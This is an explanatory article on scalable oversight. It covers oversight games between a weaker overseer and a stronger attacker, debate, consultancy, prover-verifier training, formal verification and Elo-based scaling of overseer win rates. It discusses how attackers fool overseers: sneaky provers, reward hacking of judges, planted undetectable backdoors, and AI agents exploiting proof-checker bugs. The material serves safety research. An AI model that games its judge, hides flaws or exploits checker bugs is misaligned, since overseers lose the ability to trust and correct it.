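# When a weaker overseer can beat a stronger attacker: task properties in scalable oversight

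## What is an oversight game, and what counts as the weaker side winning?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Supervision here means giving developers, or a training process, information about how good an output is, such as labels, scores or written critiques. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays reliable once models perform at a broadly human level, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or acts to mislead them.

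Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates tasks that a person can do, tasks that a person can only judge, and tasks where even a fully explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

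This matters even when a system is not vastly superhuman. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argued that the central case is an AI taking too many actions for people to check each one properly, although a person could understand any single action given enough time. Suppose a weaker reviewer must accept or reject a long program or proof from a strong model. The reviewer might be able to find a flaw in a week but have only an hour.

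### The overseer and the attacker

Researchers often model this situation as a game. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) pits an overseer, called the Guard, against a usually more capable attacker, called Houdini, and one of them wins each game. The attacker wins if the reviewer accepts the submitted program when it is flawed.

A model may play the role of attacker because researchers instructed it to, because it has aims of its own, or because training rewarded whatever earlier reviewers failed to catch. The game treats these cases alike and models the worst case, so it will overstate the danger from a system that makes only honest mistakes.

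An oversight game lets researchers measure how often the overseer wins. Engels and colleagues note that guarantees for chains of AI overseers have mostly been qualitative, while other dangerous technologies have numerical limits. In the United States, the limit for aircraft is a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the limit for a nuclear reactor is core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Researchers can play an oversight game many times with many pairs of models and fit chess-style Elo ratings to the win rates. They can then estimate how the overseer's odds change as the capability gap widens, where the gap is how much more generally capable the attacker is than the overseer.

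### Debate, consultancy and amplification

In debate, an overseer gets help from two strong models that argue against each other, each trying to win the overseer's verdict. One model defends the submitted program and the other looks for a bug, so the reviewer may only have to check one line and the input that breaks it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. They use the board game Go as an example. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of that program play the game out, the novice can count the score.

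In consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Here the program's author answers the reviewer's questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case of RLHF.

That last detail affects how much a win over consultancy shows. In their 2024 paper on large language models (LLMs), *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that a consultant forced to argue for falsehoods half the time is probably a weak baseline. They also test "open" consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it will defend, to measure how much a weak judge's verdicts would amplify the model's existing mistakes.

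Amplification strengthens the overseer by dividing the work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined result, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better assistant. A reviewer working this way would have assistants check each function of the program separately and would then judge whether the parts fit together.

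### Weaker in what respect?

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* quotes Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, asking in what way the debaters know more than the judge. The answer differs between experiments and theorems, and calling the judge "weaker" in both cases obscures the difference.

Sometimes the overseer is weaker only because it has less information. Michael and colleagues asked judges about science-fiction stories, averaging around 28,000 characters, that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote up to about 1.8% of a story per round, and the software verified that the quotes were verbatim. Debaters and judges came from the same pool of 19 people, so neither group was systematically more intelligent. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. However, talking can close this kind of gap in information,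 because the debaters could have revealed the entire story if the debates had no time limit.

An overseer with less general ability has a different problem. It can see every line of the program and still fail to follow the logic, so further quotation helps it little. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, using models as judges. On reading tasks where the judge could not see the article, debate led to better results than the judge answering alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave a small advantage or none over the judge answering alone. These results are the clearest reason not to assume that a finding about missing information also applies to missing ability.

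The sides can also differ in computing time. Theorists usually study a judge that can take only a modest number of steps while the debaters take vastly more. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also limits the honest debater to a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the dishonest debater may use exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, the honest debater might take 50², or 2,500, steps and the dishonest one 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

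The judge in such a theorem has limited time but makes no errors in the checks it completes, whereas people do make errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a human verifier who can get a check wrong, because a step that is easy for an algorithm may still be hard for a person. A theorem about a time-limited judge can therefore be correct and still fail to describe a reviewer who misreads the code. Likewise, a weak model judging a debate badly does not refute a theorem that assumes flawless checking. Limited time and unreliable checking also need different remedies, because more time will help a competent reviewer in a hurry but will do much less for one who cannot read the programming language.

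### What counts as a win

In the simplest sense, the weaker side wins by reaching a correct verdict on the case at hand. Promising this in advance requires a limit on the chance that it accepts any particular false claim, however cleverly the other side argues. Zhang and colleagues set out to prove limits of this kind. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule violates at least one of its J requirements, checking one requirement at random exposes a violation with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and 300 independent random checks, a bad schedule passes every check with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the organiser makes no mistakes. This limit holds however persuasive the attacker is, but only for tasks with requirements that can be checked separately against fixed records, and many tasks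 have none.

Most experiments instead report good average accuracy, meaning the share of correct verdicts over a set of questions. A useless overseer can score well on this measure. If 950 of 1,000 submitted programs are sound, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 flawed ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) guards against this by scoring the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and then averaging the two scores. Even then, an average reveals little about errors that follow a pattern. Model judges tend to favour answers for their length or their position on the page, and an attacker that learns of such a bias can exploit it.

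In the most demanding sense, the overseer wins if using its verdicts as training rewards produces a system that is honest and gives right answers. Accepting a wrong answer is then worse than rejecting a right one. As Elasky and colleagues explain, the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns reward, while the second only withholds a reward.

Accuracy measured before training is at best a proxy for this, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own 2024 results, which they obtained without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies the stricter test. RLAIF is the counterpart of RLHF in which an AI supplies the feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring. The paper mainly measures how accurate the trained model becomes and how much it games its judge, and treats the judge's own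 accuracy as secondary. Two equally accurate judges can differ in how easily a model games them, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot but can learn little from random mistakes.

### Rare catastrophes and frequent small errors

How well the overseer must do depends on how much harm a loss would cause. Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining the system to change its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

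Christiano states the condition formally. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what has happened. Over T decisions, the system's total loss relative to a fully aligned system should be at most on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs, halving when it runs four times as long. But if one decision can destroy most of what is at stake, ρ is so large that the bound is not useful.

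Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They aim to show that a system trained by debate makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, provided it does not deliberately hold back during training. This bound is enough only if the deployment can tolerate the remaining mistakes. So they imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours at a time and then sends back a report, after which the developers reset the machines.

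A bound on the average failure rate is much less useful when a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose each flawed program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping past the reviewer. That rate is excellent for software that formats internal reports. But if the programs control access to the company's servers and an attacker can submit 1,000 flawed ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent. High-stakes work needs either a limit on each individual failure or a barrier outside the review that stops a bad program from doing damage.

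Low stakes do not guarantee safety, though. The argument from retraining assumes that the overseer eventually scores the outputs correctly. Christiano warns that a situation can also deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes, none of which people understand. Retraining can't correct these changes if the overseer doesn't recognize them as harmful.

### Testing with known answers

If nobody can judge the stronger system, it is unclear how anyone would know that the overseer had won. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed practicing on tasks where somebody can judge it. In this design, which became known as sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, whose judgments serve as the standard. Cotra suggested, for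 instance, having people who cannot code try to match the results of a coding model trained with feedback from expert engineers.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using published answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and had a five-minute time limit.

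| Average accuracy, 2022 | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On average, people with the assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone, which is encouraging. But their individual verdicts were overconfident. When the participants' pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The samples were also small, with each figure for people based on four participants and 100 questions, after the researchers removed one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. The assistant was unreliable but was not trying to fool anyone, so the experiment tested a weaker overseer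 without a real attacker.

Later experiments included an attacker and usually replaced the people with models to save time and money. In what is now the standard design, strong models argue about questions with known answers, and a deliberately weaker model judges. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and abstract puzzles, and let the judge see both the task and the proposed answer. They measured the gap between debater and judge by how often each solved the tasks alone. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In one of the programming pairs, the debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Both judges count as "weaker", but the second solved nearly as many problems as its debater.

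It is doubtful that a weak model is a fair stand-in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the two responded differently to the same kind of help. A protocol that fails with a model as judge may therefore still work with a human judge.

Experiments that rely on known answers can only cover questions where a person or program can already tell right from wrong. Cotra's essay considers the case where no human is better than the model. It starts from the assumption that methods which worked across many fields and levels of skill would probably keep working a little beyond the best human. That assumption is reasonable for a small step past human ability but much riskier for a system far ahead of every available judge, and an experiment with an answer key cannot show whether it holds there.

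## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Some tasks need no answer key because anyone can test a proposed answer directly. A finished sudoku is correct if it keeps the printed clues and every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A checker compares the grid with the clues and checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes, whoever filled it in and however they did it, so someone who couldn't solve the puzzle can still catch an expert's mistake.

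Researchers credit the gap between checking and producing an answer, more than any other property of a task, with giving a weak overseer a chance. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) gives three requirements a checker must meet for this gap to be useful. Whether it accepts an answer must track whether the answer is true, running it must take far less effort than producing a candidate answer, and a system trained to exploit it must not be able to earn reward for false claims. The rules of sudoku meet all three, but few of the tasks people want to delegate to AI have such a checker.

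### Solving and checking in theory

Theorists often study the gap between checking an answer and producing one through a problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, and each clause has three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, checking a proposed setting takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Finding a setting that works by trying every possibility could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, about 10³⁰.

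P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, such as a satisfying setting, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, in which case every problem whose certificates can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Most theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted the question among those AI had not solved (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

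Even if the classes differ, solving might be only somewhat harder than checking. Researchers had long assumed that the gap was enormous for 3-SAT. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's bound on the running time as 2 raised to the power n × (log log n / √log n), leaving out constants and a polynomial factor. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c above zero. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the company's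 core algorithm without human input.

The gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution is therefore smaller than researchers had assumed, but every known method of solving it still takes far more computation than checking. The discovery has no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in the original paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

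Faster solving doesn't weaken an overseer who checks certificates. If someone found a practical algorithm proving P = NP, the overseer could still use the sudoku rules to reject every wrong grid, and could solve the puzzles as well. Faster solving threatens only defences that rely on the attacker being unable to compute something, as encryption does. Oversight by checking certificates therefore depends much more on how easy and reliable the check is than on how hard the task is.

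### Formal proof

Checking a mathematical proof written in prose may take an expert months, and experts miss gaps. Proof assistants such as Lean make checking easier by having the author write the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A stronger prover will find more proofs, but neither its intelligence nor confident phrasing can get a false theorem through a kernel that works correctly.

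The largest demonstration came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading it at one line per second without sleep would need more than six months. Yet a day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

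Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documents how the proof was checked. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes. At that point, nobody understood the argument (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026). This is close to the ideal case for an overseer, who could trust the verdict without being able to follow the proof.

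### What the kernel leaves to the overseer

The communities' certificate rests on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Software can answer the last three almost unaided. The first requires people, because the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning.

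*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, and specialists in number theory and Lean had vetted it. Those communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof.

A formal statement may not match the paper's theorem. Szeider compared the formal statement behind OpenAI's 3-SAT result with the paper and found that it correctly expressed the intended theorem, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main one. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the label "verified in Lean" applied only to this weaker version, not to the headline theorem.

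The problem is more serious with software. Suppose a model must write a sorting program and prove it correct. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, which is easy to notice for sorting. But nobody has a complete specification for a request like "manage these servers without endangering customers' data", and an overseer who lets the attacker write one loses most of the advantage of checking.

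The kernel can also have bugs, and a stronger prover is better at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people in the field worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the statement it was given. Breitner knew of no agent that had tried this without explicit instructions. The defence is to run several independently written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, and to write checkers with formal proofs of their own correctness. Breitner's checker con-leche is one of these, and the community ran it on the Riemann proof.

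Running a program gives a weaker version of the same protection. In a toy experiment, Reddy and Karmakar generated up to 2,048 short arithmetic programs per task and kept whichever one a checker scored highest. One checker ran each program on eight test inputs, while the other had learned to predict the score from surface features. With 2,048 candidates, the first checker's picks got 83% of the test points right on average, compared with 10% for the second checker's picks. The second checker did better with about 512 candidates than with 2,048, because a larger pool contains more bad programs that happen to look good. The first checker could not misjudge a program, though, because the same eight inputs defined success. Outside a toy experiment, the choice of test inputs is a specification that can itself be wrong.

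### Tasks with many acceptable answers

A task can have many acceptable answers and still be easy to check if one test works for all of them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for a network containing a loop. Countless networks qualify, and a judge can confirm any of them by tracing the loop. Without such a test, checking can be harder than producing, because a producer needs only one good answer and can choose the kind it knows best, while a judge has to rule on whatever answer it receives.

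How hard an answer is to check can depend on what the overseer requires the producer to submit. Suppose the task is to name a number of about 600 digits that is the product of exactly two primes. A computer can do this in moments by multiplying two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether an arbitrary 600-digit number has that form, so producing an answer is easier than checking it. This difficulty disappears if the overseer also requires the two primes.

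Chandak and colleagues measured how much worse a judge does without a usable test. They had models grade free-form answers to difficult problems from a mathematics benchmark, and compared the verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it could see the correct answer. A model with 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many, reached 0.72 without it. The smaller model graded better because it had the correct answer, which an overseer lacks when the attacker knows more than anyone else.

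Research proposals have no answer key, and no certificate that a judge could check, unless someone does the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

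With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, and a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance. The shortfall against the human estimate is too large for chance to explain. TASTE measures only judging, so it can't establish that writing a good proposal is easier than recognising one. However, the November models were far more capable in general than their predecessors and showed no sign of judging better, which suggests that gains in general capability can't be relied on to improve an overseer's judgment of research. If people match the experts' labels only 77% of the time, the labels are partly a matter of opinion.

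### Claims that no flaw exists

A reviewer can confirm that a program has a bug by running it on an input that crashes it, but there may be no short proof that no input crashes it. 3-SAT has the same asymmetry. Values for the variables that make a formula true prove that it has a solution, but nobody knows whether every formula without a solution has a short proof of that fact, and most theorists doubt it.

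Unfortunately, safety claims tend to have the second form. A reviewer who approves a program asserts that nothing in it is dangerous. If a specification exists, a formal proof can support such a claim. Otherwise, the overseer has to search for dangers, perhaps with help from debate or amplification.

Random testing works fairly well against accidental flaws, for the same reason that random checks catch a bad conference schedule. But an attacker who chooses where to put the flaw can make random testing hopeless by having the program misbehave on just one of 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A tester who had tried a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about a trillionth of the possibilities.

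Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that flaws can be hidden in machine-learning models in this way. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on. Their first theorem concerns an overseer who can query a model but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The altered model will therefore do as well as the original on any test the overseer can construct. Whoever holds the key can choose the model's output for almost any input by changing that input slightly.

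The condition about signatures holds exactly when there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. If P = NP, they don't, so assuming they exist is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP, but most of modern cryptography depends on that assumption. Computational hardness didn't matter to the sudoku checker, but here it helps the attacker. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help the overseer, because it is an exhaustive search at every size that matters.

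The second theorem covers an overseer who can inspect the complete network and its training data. If the model was trained with a simple method called random Fourier features, even this overseer can't feasibly tell a clean model from a backdoored one, assuming that a lattice cryptography problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This result is much narrower, and it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large language model from an overseer who inspects the weights. Neither theorem rules out disabling a backdoor without finding it, or controlling the training so that nobody can insert one. But if an attacker may have trained a model, even a long clean record under testing is weak evidence about it.

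### How well models check each other's work

Most work that people give to AI systems is harder to check than a sudoku but easier to check than code with a planted backdoor, and the overseer is increasingly another model. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured how well models could check mathematical proofs written in prose. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists then spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and marked 42% of the steps wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient support. The researchers asked 29 models to grade the same steps.

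The best checker, GPT-5, scored 86.5% on the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Other weak checkers also accepted nearly everything, which is more dangerous for an overseer than rejecting correct steps.

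Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving directly. Each of the three models that wrote the solutions graded its own work, and on most problems it graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as strong as the system it checks. This is a low bar, however, because a model that marks all its own steps as correct will grade exactly as many correctly as it wrote correctly, so any ability to spot errors puts the first share above the second. Less encouragingly, the checkers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve such problems, and the researchers suspect that checking requires some minimum solving ability.

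Longer reasoning improved checking more than majority voting did. When the open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length before giving its verdicts, its score on a stricter measure, which penalises lopsided checkers, rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss model made no meaningful difference. A weak overseer with a fixed budget should probably use it for one careful check rather than many quick ones.

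The more important question for oversight is what happens as the model writing the solutions gets stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had every model check solutions from every other. All the problems had known answers, which the checkers didn't see. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

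Checkers usually recognised correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, but they caught far fewer errors by strong models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made superficial mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. None of these models was trying to deceive anyone, so a deliberate attacker would presumably be even harder to catch.

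Checking accuracy, with correct and wrong solutions weighted equally, rose steadily with the checker's own ability on problems of medium difficulty but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the checkers' written reasoning, which showed that the models often solved the problem again and compared answers. A checker that works this way has no advantage over a solver. When checkers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39% of the rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own attempt.

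Newer models have overtaken all of these, and a 2026 model would score far higher on the same problems. The dependence on the author's strength is harder to dismiss, because an overseer will always face the errors of the strongest systems of its day. Neither benchmark tested a checker that had a procedure to follow, like the one for checking a sudoku, which may explain why their results differ from the case of the Riemann proof.

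### Training a model to write checkable answers

If the difficulty of checking depends on what the producer hands in, developers can train the producer to hand in work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then retrained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

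The researchers also gave the solutions to people with little time to read them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. So the training made honest work easier to check, but it also produced a better attacker. Developers who use the method have to be sure whether they are deploying the honest version or the attacker.

The prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues named this loss the legibility tax. A developer under competitive pressure may decline to use the method if that means giving up a quarter of a model's correct answers.

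Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this tax by dividing the job between two models. The first, the solver, is trained only for correctness and then frozen. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers so that the verifier learns to resist them. Kim and Lee prove that the translator always keeps the solver's answer at equilibrium, when neither the translators nor the verifier can gain by changing strategy. The verifier then accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all wrong solutions, regardless of who wrote them.

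They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, using small models that were already old in 2026.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, since it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the ordinary game's drop to 22.3% may overstate the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of the drop.

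They also report that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people can check them more accurately. A translation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. That hardly matters for a sum, where the overseer only needs a valid argument, but it matters a good deal if the overseer wants to know why a model recommended one supplier over another, because the translator is rewarded for making a convincing case for the recommendation, whatever the solver's actual reasons were.

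## How are starting advantage and growth rate put into numbers?

The checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested caught fewer errors by stronger models. Percentages like theirs are hard to compare across tasks and even harder to extend to untested models. Engels and colleagues convert such percentages into ratings, then ask how quickly each side's rating rises as models become more capable in general.

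### From win rates to ratings

They use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has game rating G and the attacker has game rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten.

| Overseer's lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
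| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Suppose each wrong solution in Zhou and colleagues' tests counts as one game, which the checker wins by rejecting the solution. Then Qwen2.5-72B's 68% win rate against the small model corresponds to a lead of 131 points, and its 17% against the stronger model to a deficit of 275, a difference of about 400 points. Even a respectable win rate falls far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. On this scale, an overseer that loses only once in 100,000 games needs a lead of 2,000 points.

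Each model gets two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as attacker, because the roles call for different skills. A model that hides bugs well may be poor at finding them. The researchers have every model play both roles against the others and record the win rates in a table, with a row for each overseer and a column for each attacker. With fifteen models, they would fit 30 ratings to 225 win rates.

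An optimisation program finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Suppose overseer P beats attacker X in 75% of games and attacker Y in 50%, while overseer Q beats X in 50%. P is then 191 points above X and level with Y, and Q is level with X. That puts Q 191 points below Y, so Q should beat Y 25% of the time. If Q actually wins 40%, no set of ratings reproduces all four results, and the program chooses the ratings that fit them best. Engels and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by refitting the ratings to 200 random resamples of the data.

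The ratings are based on averages, so they don't show whether errors follow a pattern. An overseer that wins 90% of its games has a lead of about 380 points, but it has no lead if all its losses fall on one kind of task and the attacker can choose the task.

### The double ReLU curve

Engels and colleagues then plot each model's game rating against its general rating, which is its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expect the curve to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play, like a toddler who doesn't know the legal moves in chess. Above that level, more general ability improves its play until it plays as well as the game allows, as any competent adult does at tic-tac-toe. After that, further ability makes no difference.

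They write the game rating E of a model with general rating g as

E(g) = E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. E₁ is the game rating of a model that can't play. The game rating starts rising at g₁, the lowest general rating at which a model can play, and stops rising at g₂, the saturation point, where the second ReLU starts to cancel the first. The slope α is the number of game-rating points gained per point of general rating between g₁ and g₂. With E₁ = 600, g₁ = 1150, g₂ = 1300 and α = 2, a model with a general rating of 1200 has a game rating of 700, and every model above 1300 has a game rating of 900.

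The overseer's role and the attacker's role each have their own curve. A set of models may cover only part of a curve, so the researchers fit four versions: a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and the full curve. They choose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each additional parameter. A floor or ceiling is worth including only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. If the criterion selects the plain line, there was too little evidence to justify including a plateau, but one may still lie just beyond the strongest model tested.

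### Counting-to-21

Engels and colleagues first tried the curve on a game unrelated to oversight. Two players count up from 1, each saying one to four consecutive numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins.

Working backwards from 21 shows how the first player can always win. A player who stops at 16 can reach 21 on their next turn, because the opponent has to stop at 17, 18, 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, a player who stops at 11 can reach 16, one who stops at 6 can reach 11, and one who stops at 1 can reach 6. So the first player says "1" and stops. Each time the opponent says k numbers, the first player then says 5 − k, which is always legal because k is between 1 and 4. This takes the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21.

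A child who knows this rule and moves first will beat any opponent, including a superintelligent one. The first player starts in a winning position, and using it takes so little skill that the player soon reaches saturation. The second player can win only if the first misses a number in the sequence. An overseer would like to have the same kind of advantage as the first player, which the sudoku checker already has.

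The researchers had each model write a short Python program that read the moves so far and chose the next one, and then played the programs against each other. A program lost if it crashed. The 2025 results showed all three parts of the curve. Models with low general ratings often failed to make legal moves, those in the middle improved roughly linearly with rating, and those at the top reliably used the winning strategy. The plateau was higher for first players than for second players, as the theory predicts.

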